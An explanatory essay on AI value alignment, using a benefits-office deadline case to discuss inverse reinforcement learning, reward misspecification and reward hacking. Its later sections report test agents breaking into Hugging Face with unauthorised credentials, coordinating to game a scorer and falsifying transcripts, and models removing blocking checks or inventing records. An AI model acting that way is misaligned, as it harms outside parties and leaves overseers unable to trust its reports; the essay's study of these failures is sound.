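# Whether an algorithm can be trusted to translate human intention, judgment and compassion faithfully

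## What does it mean for an algorithm to translate human values faithfully?

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that turns an input into an output. Offices and companies have long used algorithms to sort applications and estimate risks. More recently, people have begun to put questions of judgment to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. People who hand a decision to such a system usually hope for roughly the outcome they would have wanted, and for the sympathy they would have shown if they had handled the case themselves.

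Researchers mostly discuss this hope as "value alignment", the task of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of the term varied widely and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. "Translation" is a narrower idea. It requires people to turn what they care about into something a machine can act on, and then requires somebody to turn what the machine did back into reasons a person can follow.

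### A late application

Suppose a benefits office automates its rule "refuse late applications". A woman's form arrives nine days after the deadline because she was in hospital. The program compares the dates and refuses her application.

The rule's wording leaves out the intention behind it. Perhaps the office wanted people to claim promptly and to be able to close its monthly accounts. Refusing this applicant does little to serve that intention, since a deadline can't make someone in a hospital bed claim sooner. But the office still has to close its accounts, so the intention counts slightly against her as well as for her.

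Somebody therefore has to use judgment, which here means seeing that the hospital stay makes this case different and deciding how much the difference matters. A caseworker who sees the difference may still lack the discretion to act on it, meaning the authority to depart from the usual rule because of the facts of a case.

Compassion is a response to her hardship. A caseworker could judge correctly that the deadline should not count, accept the form, and leave it at the bottom of a six-week pile. A compassionate caseworker would notice that she has come home to no income, and would move the form up or phone her instead of posting another questionnaire. Compassion can also be a reason to relax the rule when the caseworker judges that there is no excuse, as when an applicant forgot the date and has nothing to eat.

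### Written-out algorithms and trained models

In a written-out algorithm, a programmer states every step. The office's program might be a single line that refuses any application received after the deadline. Anyone can read it and predict what it will do. The programmer can also repair it by adding exceptions, but someone has to think of each one in advance. An exception for applicants who were in hospital on the deadline, for example, would not cover a man who applied late because his daughter was in hospital, or a woman who applied late because the hospital discharged her the evening before.

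Nobody writes out the steps a trained model follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers give the model examples, and when it makes mistakes a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called weights. The office could train a model on fifty thousand past decisions. If caseworkers used to excuse people whose forms were late because they were in hospital, the model might learn to excuse them too. It might equally learn to favour any late form with a letter attached, because hospital patients tend to attach letters. The two patterns give the same result on most files.

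Language models come from the same method applied to text. Developers break the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict the next one. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes training runs on trillions of tokens, drawn largely from the open web. Web pages from one archive make up 85.3 per cent of Dolma, a published corpus. Human values enter at this stage only as patterns in what people have written, and what people write about more often has more influence.

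A model with no further training continues text and makes a poor assistant. Developers next train it on example answers, and then on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those pairs to give any answer a score. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the goal, in essence, as making this quantity as large as possible:

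J(θ) = E[ r(o) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, o for an output, and E for the average over the training questions and the model's answers. The reward function r assigns each output a number, r(o), and training pushes that number up. Newer methods often replace the reward model with a fixed rule that compares the output with a reference answer, which suits arithmetic. The late application has no reference answer, so its reward has to be based on somebody's preferences.

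The score is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Raters who compare two draft letters to the applicant can reward the kinder one, but the comparison does not take into account whether she can pay her rent.

### Opacity

A small model can be easy to follow. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for public bodies from the Alan Turing Institute, starts from the simplest case:

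y = a + bx + ε

In the linear model y = a + bx + ε, suppose x is the number of days an application is late and y is a score in favour of refusal. Each extra day then adds b to the score, while a is the starting level and ε is the error. The effect of lateness is constant and always runs in the same direction, and there is only one input to keep in mind. Large models have none of these properties. They take in huge numbers of inputs, and the effect of each depends on the values of the others, so there may be no short way to say what the hospital letter contributed.

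Leslie notes that even a network with a hundred million parameters is, formally, a "mathematical glass box", because every step is a calculation that an engineer can inspect and repeat. But the engineer lacks an account of the part each step plays in producing the result. Opacity means that people cannot follow the system's steps or restate them as reasons, even with full access to it. A company can end secrecy by publishing its model's weights, but the model will remain opaque.

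It is not settled how deep the difficulty goes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of current models as "poorly understood", which leaves room for progress. But *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) allows that users may be unable, even in theory, to understand why an opaque system produces an output.

### Translation in and translation out

The two directions of translation come from Leslie's guide. Translation in happens during design, when people put their purposes and values into a system by choosing a goal, a measurable proxy for it, the data and the categories. The machine then processes the resulting quantities. Translation out happens at the point of use, when a staff member puts the result back into everyday terms for the person it affects. Leslie holds that AI systems are neither intentional nor accountable, so he makes people responsible for both translations.

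Under his "translation rule", the human choices and social values that people translate into a system are "directly proportional" to the explanation and justification that they must translate out. The rule sets only a rough amount of explanation, because nobody has units for measuring values or explanation, and it does not require an account of every calculation.

Leslie compares two hypothetical systems. One looks for early cancers in medical scans. Its inputs are mostly points in an image and carry little social meaning, but it raises serious ethical concerns, above all patient safety. A doctor therefore owes the patient a justification of the system's safety more than an interpretation of its categories. The other system estimates risks to children for a social work department, and its inputs may include welfare records, mental health records and family history of crime. A social worker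 who receives a high score has to work out what those records mean for this particular family, bearing in mind that past discrimination may have shaped the records, and then justify acting on the score. Leslie asks for empathy in that work as well as reasonableness.

The benefits program is closer to the second case than its single line of code suggests. It only compares dates, but the choice of deadline and the decision to accept no excuse for missing it reflect views about what the office may fairly demand of people. By Leslie's rule, the refused applicant should hear a defence of those choices, not just that the form arrived nine days late.

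### Three tests of faithfulness

A translation can be wrong even when the result looks right, so "faithful" needs a careful definition. The late application suggests three tests, each harder to pass than the last.

The *same verdict* standard requires the system to decide as the person would have. If a fair-minded caseworker would accept the form, a system that accepts it passes. A model that favours any late form with a letter attached also passes.

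The decision must also rest on the *same considerations* the caseworker would have weighed, in this case that the applicant could not have applied in time. Philosophers and AI researchers similarly distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits the distinction to a 2026 paper by Haas and colleagues.

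Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, break moral competence into parts that an examiner can score: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. They also criticise existing tests because these tend to use ready-made scenarios with the moral features highlighted. In a real benefits file, the hospital letter isn't highlighted, and a good caseworker might want to know whether anyone at the applicant's home could have posted the form.

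The match must hold when the circumstances change. The hospital stay might have lasted one afternoon or ended two months before the deadline, or the patient might have been the applicant's son. A caseworker who excused the applicant because "she could not have applied in time" will change her answer in some of these cases and keep it in others. A system that has only learned to respond to the word "hospital" will excuse the applicant in all of them. Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes to expose imitation by challenging an argument one inferential step at a time, on the expectation that a facsimile will fail under such challenges.

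The last test matters most for a system that will handle thousands of files, because nobody can check its verdicts on future cases in advance. In a paper described in a University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) news report, Haas's co-author May and his colleagues call competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

Human caseworkers do not always pass these tests either, and two of them may disagree about the same file. "Same verdict" therefore has to mean the verdict that a particular person would give or a particular standard would require, and the choice of person or standard can change the outcome.

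### Faithful to what?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out the six main candidates, two of which are kinds of preference. It mostly considers one person directing one machine. In our example, that person is the manager of the benefits office.

A system that follows the manager's *instructions* refuses the application. Gabriel objects to this approach with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He also cites the computer game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

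A system that follows the manager's *intentions* does what he meant. If he set the deadline to discourage dawdling, it accepts the form. This requires background knowledge about how people and institutions work, and the system inherits any fault in the intention. Suppose he set the deadline to save money by turning away as many people as he lawfully could. The system would then refuse her, and would probably find better grounds than the one-line program had.

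*Revealed preferences* are preferences inferred from behaviour. Suppose overworked caseworkers have for years refused late forms without opening the attached letters. A system that learns from the files will treat refusal as the office's preference. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, points out that preferences also adapt to circumstances, and people who have had little may come to expect little. If applicants stop appealing because appeals never worked, they will look content in the files.

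*Informed preferences* are what the manager would want if he were rational and knew the facts. A decent manager would accept the form once he learned about the hospital, but a mean one may know everything and still prefer to refuse it. This is because, as Gabriel notes, citing David Hume, full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal.

Once we consider *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for a person, it matters a great deal whose interests they are. The money would be just as good for the applicant's neighbour who forgot the deadline as for the applicant. If the fund can't pay both, interests alone don't determine who should get the money.

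*Values* are the widest target. A system aligned with them does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. Hardship can count, and so can fairness to people who applied on time. Most societies would presumably accept the form, though one that prized strict equality before the rule might not. For Gabriel, the difficulties are which values to choose and who has the right to choose them. He proposes combining the targets under principles that people select by a fair process, without waiting for agreement on the true moral theory. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to use. It instead defines them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else, so that researchers can ask people about choices they have made using those criteria.

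Assuming a single manager was a simplification. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has tended to assume one human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider people other than the user. In the benefits office, the users are the staff, but the applicant, who never touches the system, has the most to lose from it.

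### From Wiener to Weizenbaum

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) retold old tales about magic that grants wishes literally. He gave an industrial version in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. If people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A benefits decision differs because an applicant can appeal against a refusal, which gives the office a chance to correct a badly stated purpose.

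Wiener also saw that the people in charge might be unable to follow what the machine was doing. His example was a checkers program that adjusted the weights it gave to different factors according to which past games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. He argued that such methods keep designers and operators from effectively understanding many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Even if a machine is fully comprehensible in principle, people might not understand what it did until long after the task was over. In his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019), he returned to the problem of having to ask a machine the right questions in advance without fully understanding how it will answer them.

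The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum took up the question after he watched people attribute human qualities to ELIZA, a simple conversation program he had written. Wiener had worried about putting the wrong purpose into a machine, but Weizenbaum argued in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, that people should never leave important decisions to computers, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

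## Can a machine work out what people value from what they do and say?

Few people could write down everything they care about, but their actions show much of it. If a clerk has decided thousands of late applications, a machine might be able to infer from those decisions values she never put into words. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. It works backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward function they seem to be pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and trains a system to score well on it.

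Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual form of the problem. A person in some situation, or state, takes an action, and the action leads with certain probabilities to a new state. Her *policy* is what she does in every state. The learner sees the policy and looks for a reward function that would account for it. For this it needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people get from what they value to what they do. The crudest model is that people always take the best action. A more forgiving one, called Boltzmann rationality, is that they take better actions more often:

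P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a and chooses well afterwards. The sum runs over every action b open to her, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions. She chooses at random when β = 0 and makes fewer mistakes as β grows.

Suppose 100 people applied late because they were ill, and the clerk excused 90 of them. The formula then gives β × (Q(excuse) − Q(refuse)) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The learner infers that she prefers to excuse ill people and that the ten refusals were slips, but only because it assumed that β was positive before processing any files.

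### One record, three clerks

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer if it assumes nothing about how well people choose. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, which turns her values into behaviour and includes every bias and lapse. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever the reward.

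The clerk's record therefore fits at least three accounts of her, and the choice among them matters. Suppose the office is redesigning its form and asks the machine whether she would want a tick-box that gives an automatic extension to anyone who was in hospital.

| Account of the clerk | Reward for excusing ill applicants | How she chooses | Advice on the tick-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values leniency and acts well | Positive | Usually takes the action with the higher reward | Add it |
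| Values strictness and acts badly | Negative | Usually takes the action with the lower reward | Leave it out |
| Follows a habit and values neither | Zero | Excuses most ill people whatever the reward | No reason either way |

None of this would matter if the machine only had to copy her decisions on ordinary files. But the tick-box is a new choice, so the machine has to infer what she was trying to achieve.

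People do act against their own values, so the strict account is less perverse than it sounds. A clerk might believe in deadlines, give in whenever a caller sounds tired, and be cross with herself by the evening. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which account is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation. If she added the tick-box herself, the lenient account would treat this as a good decision and the strict account as one more mistake.

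Researchers measure how badly the machine can go wrong by its *regret*, the gap between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the chosen policy earned. Suppose the right decision on the tick-box is worth 1 to the clerk and the wrong one −1. A machine that adds the box has a regret of 0 if she is lenient and 2 if she is strict. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues: whatever the machine does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

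### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the same facts, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that following this advice does not resolve the difficulty.

A clerk with strict values would behave exactly like one with lenient values if she also acted on her values in reverse. If the pair (p, R) describes the lenient clerk, where R is her values and p is the way she acts on them, then (−p, −R) describes the strict one. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour. Reversing both adds only about two minus signs to a program, so a preference for short programs isn't enough to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

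The habit account is also very short. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the clerk's policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The habit account adds only the words "whatever the reward" to the policy. An equally short explanation is that she wanted to do exactly what she did on every file, including the ten refusals.

A colleague might say that the clerk believes in leniency, but that the ten refusals came on Friday afternoons with a queue at the desk. This explanation is longer because it has to specify when the clerk errs and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They only conjecture that reasonable explanations are longer than the degenerate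 ones, since nobody has formally defined "reasonable". The minus-sign argument doesn't need this conjecture, but it does need a sensible programming language, because a contrived one could give any explanation a one-character name.

They connect the result with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The premises needed here, which they call "normative assumptions", concern which values people are likely to have and what counts as acting sensibly on them. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what a third person wants and when that person has made a mistake. The theorem limits what a machine can learn from behaviour alone, but not what it could learn with good assumptions.

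### What a behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate instead give the learner a correct behavioural model and ask what remains uncertain. Under Boltzmann rationality, very little that matters remains uncertain, as long as the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. The clerk's record fixes the product of carefulness and strength of preference at 2.2, so a careful clerk with mild views looks the same as a careless one with strong views, but both prefer excusing. In general, the learner recovers a reward function that ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. Under a model in which people choose perfectly, the learner recovers which policies are best but usually not how the others rank.

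None of this carries over to a new environment. For example, the clerk may seem indifferent about referring doubtful cases to a hardship panel that grants half of them. She might value each grant at 100 and each rejection at −100, or the reverse. The average is zero either way, so her behaviour is the same. If the machine then applies what it learned at an office where the panel grants 51 per cent, referring a case is worth 2 on one reward function and −2 on the other, and the machine has no basis for choosing between them. Because the hidden rewards can be arbitrarily large, a tiny change in the environment is enough to cause this problem. Skalse and Abate prove that if the probabilities of actions' outcomes change even slightly, the reward functions that fit the old data include some as far apart as their measure allows. The same holds for a change in the *discount factor*, the rate at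 which a reward loses value by coming later.

This ambiguity is milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's in that data from several environments can reduce it, as earlier work by Cao and colleagues showed. Watching the clerk at both offices would therefore help.

The behavioural model will also be wrong to some degree, since a fully accurate one would require a complete understanding of human behaviour. Some errors are harmless. If the learner misjudges β, it gets the strength of the clerk's preferences wrong but their order right. But even a slight error about her discount factor, or about what her actions lead to, can make the inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. Such errors are easy to make, because the standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, and a large body of research suggests that they don't.

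Mistakes about which options a person had can be just as serious. Suppose the clerk never phones applicants in trouble because her office has no outside line. A learning algorithm that assumes she could have phoned will infer that she doesn't much care about them.

These results concern what a learner can guarantee in the worst case. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of the person caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate advise using the method cautiously, checking the learned rewards and combining behavioural data with other kinds.

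### When the reward leaves something out

An office could write the reward function itself instead of inferring it from what people do and say. It would then depend on proxies, which are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody optimises for it.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes proxies that give the right concerns the wrong weights, proxies that measure a concern by the wrong thing, and proxies that measure it over too narrow a range. For example, an office might give speed too much weight, measure hardship by counting complaints, or survey only applicants who have email. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adds proxies that give a little credit for a step toward the goal. A system might earn a small reward for each day a file is "under active review" and a large reward for settling it,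 but then have to wait a long time for the next file. If so, its best average score may come from never settling anything.

The plainest error is omission, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it becomes disastrous. Their example is a system that ranks posts for the users of a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose to tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement. Here is one path it could take:

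| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score the system maximises | What the designers value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers gain, because revenue and engagement were low and easy to improve, so somebody who checked the results early would have found the proxy working well. Past the midpoint, the system keeps raising its score, but every further increase makes the designers worse off.

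The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total value will eventually fall below any given level if two conditions hold. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less and takes more resources to produce. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In a benefits office, the omitted attribute might be how long an applicant goes without money for food. A legal right to an emergency payment would limit that time.

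The paper also shows two ways to prevent the loss. The designers could require the system to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, but this is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed. They could instead revise the proxy regularly, each time naming what they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

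### When the reward is almost right

Listing everything people care about would not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how strict a test of closeness to human values must be to exclude every agent with "catastrophic" values. An agent's values are catastrophic if, as its power to optimise grows without limit, the expected result becomes the worst possible by human standards.

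In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and the test limits the share of states on which the agent and the humans disagree. If people regard no state as perfect, a single disagreement is enough for catastrophe. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which has four possible settings. People rate these 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that causes a crash, 0. The agent agrees about the first three but gives the crash its highest rating, 1. Twenty switches would have over a million settings, and even a test that allowed only one error in a million would be too weak. The test can be looser if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic agent then has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more.

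When the states of the world form a continuum, no test of this kind works, however strict, because some value function will always match the human one almost everywhere but assign a very high value to a tiny region around the worst state.

In a further model, the agent cares about every attribute that people care about and can differ from them only in how it trades those attributes off. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals served and about customer satisfaction. It may serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing. Such an agent can reduce human value to a given level if and only if people rate some efficient outcome that low. An outcome is efficient if nobody could improve one attribute without reducing another. The worst outcome requires an oddly shaped set of possibilities, which Cross and colleagues admit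 is not very natural.

They also make clear that they have shown only that such values exist, not that they are likely. The spike in particular is artificial, and training may rarely produce anything like it. The results also assume unlimited optimisation. A program that can only accept or refuse a form has little room to find a spike, while a system free to redesign forms, staffing and rules to raise its score has much more. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit the search, such as "quantilizers", which pick at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always choosing the single best.

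### What written principles add

If the clerk explains, "I excuse people who could not have applied in time", she gives the machine evidence that 90 excused files do not. Her explanation covers the man whose daughter was in hospital, and it counts against the strict account of her. Believing her still means assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

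Developers of language models now write such explanations at length. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly gives reasons and asks the model to use judgment. It warns that a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help even when this doesn't serve the person, might teach the model that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised since, puts more weight on whose instructions come first. OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of the business that builds on the model, which generally outrank the user's. In the benefits office, the agency's instruction to refuse late forms would normally prevail over an applicant's plea.

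*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems with people who draft contracts, since both have to turn their intentions into something workable and lose part of them in the process. Drafters make mistakes, can't foresee every circumstance, and stop when more detail would cost too much. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, a court can ask what the parties would have meant, but a language model has to fill such a gap by itself, in the middle of a conversation.

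The words people use to express their values can also be ambiguous. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a factory that pollutes a region and brings it jobs. One person defends the factory for the good of the community, and another opposes it for the same reason. Similarly, "Be compassionate to applicants" could justify waiving the deadline for the woman in hospital, or keeping to it so that the fund lasts until the end of the year for everybody else.

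### Whose values, and are preferences the right target?

So far the machine has learned from one clerk, but an office has many, and Tzeng and Dignum stress that values differ between people and cultures and change over time. People also compromise temporarily without giving up what they believe. In one of their examples, an employee who values honesty withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to. A machine that learned only from that negotiation would underestimate how much she values honesty. Tzeng and Dignum regard combining different people's values as a moral and political choice that better optimisation cannot make.

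Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the problem starts with treating values as preferences. A preference ranks one option over another without giving the reasons, so a machine has little basis for extending the ranking to a new case. Reward functions lose still more information. One that scores each moment separately can't easily represent keeping a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier. Using a single number also assumes that people can always weigh their values against each other. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

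They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For the benefits office, this would mean agreeing on what a good decision-maker there does, rather than targeting the clerks' individual preferences. The proposal accounts for the fact that a clerk may apply a rule she would have voted against, which a preference model handles badly. It also gives applicants a say.

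A negotiated standard still faces the earlier difficulties. Someone has to decide who negotiates it, and the parties may agree on the wording but disagree about what it requires. The machine then has to interpret the standard, and will probably learn how from examples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their paper as a research agenda and say they don't aim to argue decisively for any one claim.

### What assumptions about people can do

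The theorems about behaviour apply to a learner that knows almost nothing about people, but practical systems don't have to start from so little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. On this view, people should make more mistakes when they are hurried and fewer when they have thought for longer.

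That would help a lot in distinguishing the three clerks. If the ten refusals came at the end of busy days and the excuses came after careful reading, the lenient account explains the pattern. The strict account is then true only if she goes wrong most often when she is trying hardest, and the habit account doesn't easily explain why she read the letters at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that the assumption "may avoid" the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and doubted it, partly because it seems extremely difficult in practice to work out what counts as a sensible use of a human brain. The assumption also leaves some doubt about a clerk who gives in to tired callers after long and conscientious thought. But a machine can advise on a tick-box without being certain, as a colleague of hers would have to.

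Human writing is another source of assumptions. In novels, complaints, judgments and advice columns, people often explain what somebody wanted and where she went wrong. A language model trained on such text picks up many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought that these models might approximate the meaning of many value words, which would explain why the models often apply those words correctly and can do simple moral reasoning. The researchers also thought that language models on their own were poor models of human beings, and wanted to build the language models' knowledge of words into more structured models of how people decide.

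This reply is substantial, because a language model asked about the woman in hospital can predict that most people would accept her form, even if it has never seen a file from the office. Such predictions are most reliable where people largely agree and have written a lot, and they reproduce the gaps and errors in that writing. A system can also accurately predict what people would approve of and still be trained to pursue something else.

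## When a system understands what was meant, does it act on it?

A system can go against people's intentions because it misreads what they meant, or because it understands them and does something else. Suppose the manager of the benefits office tells an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, to "clear the late applications by Friday". An agent that takes "clear" to mean "refuse" has misread him. Another agent might correctly explain that he wants every letter read and every case decided, but still mark all the files "reviewed" without opening them, because the office counts review marks.

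A clearer instruction would help the first agent. It would do nothing for the second, which could have written the clearer instruction itself.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a likely case of misreading. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover those too. Other cases, which OpenAI found by probing its models, are harder to explain as misunderstandings. Models used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and made up replacements for lost records without telling the user. Few people who ask for lost records want invented ones, and a model trained on human writing has had ample opportunity to learn that.

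Misreading should become rarer as models improve, since a better model can infer more accurately what people usually want. But an agent can understand what the manager wants and still not pursue it, and there is no similar reason to expect this failure to become rarer. The same understanding can help the agent evade his checks. If it can tell which files he spot-checks, it can read only those. A stronger agent can also work unattended for longer and find more ways to reach a goal, including some that nobody thought to forbid.

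### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' messages and transcripts.

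The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The instructions made clear that no other route would count. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had impossible tasks and looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR attributes roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol,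 a publicly available model, running with its cybersecurity filters off for the test.

The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but added that its peers were doing it and that the task was impossible, and concluded, "We should continue." METR saw no case of an agent deciding that the attack was an intended part of its task.

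A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had proposed the plan backed down. METR searched the roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did, in some cases because they didn't regard it as their task.

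An early account in Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating, but this is hard to reconcile with the reasoning METR published a month later. However, METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness, so nobody knows what share of the 700 wrote that the attack was not allowed.

The agents' one misunderstanding was about the scorer, which they believed would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the hidden data. OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents had worked out the data by a shortcut within hours, so they could have passed by handing it in. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent falsified some entries, though as far as METR could see only in small trials. Their mistaken belief is good evidence that they understood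 the rule, because an agent has no need to hide how it got an answer unless it expects the method to count against it.

One rival explanation is that the agents were confused about whose instructions to follow. A researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as orders. This can explain only part of what happened. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, while 97 mentioned gaining access to the scorer or to information about it. An AI system classified the agents, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

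METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the resulting summaries may be too charitable. OpenAI chose which dates METR investigated and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

In its summary, OpenAI calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and notes that the models were running under reduced safeguards. Its full technical report also describes two earlier events, in which agents used the same shared system to communicate in May and later compromised it, leading to an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings or failed to act on them.

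### How training can separate knowing from doing

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever behaviour raises its average reward, E[r(o)], which has no term for what anyone meant. A model may therefore represent the intention accurately while training strengthens different behaviour that scores higher.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well without doing the task. This differs from the harm a system does by pursuing a poor proxy for what people want. A program that maximises a website's advertising revenue at the expense of its users still brings in the revenue, whereas a program that hacked its reward would alter the accounts to show revenue that didn't exist.

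Suppose developers train an agent on difficult benefits files and give it one point for every file that a scorer accepts. With honest work, the scorer accepts 20 per cent. If the agent invents a missing document, the scorer accepts 60 per cent, the developers catch the forgery in 10 per cent, and the remaining attempts earn nothing. Let k be the number of points the agent loses when they catch it. The average rewards are then:

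Honest work: 0.2

Forgery: 0.6 − 0.1k

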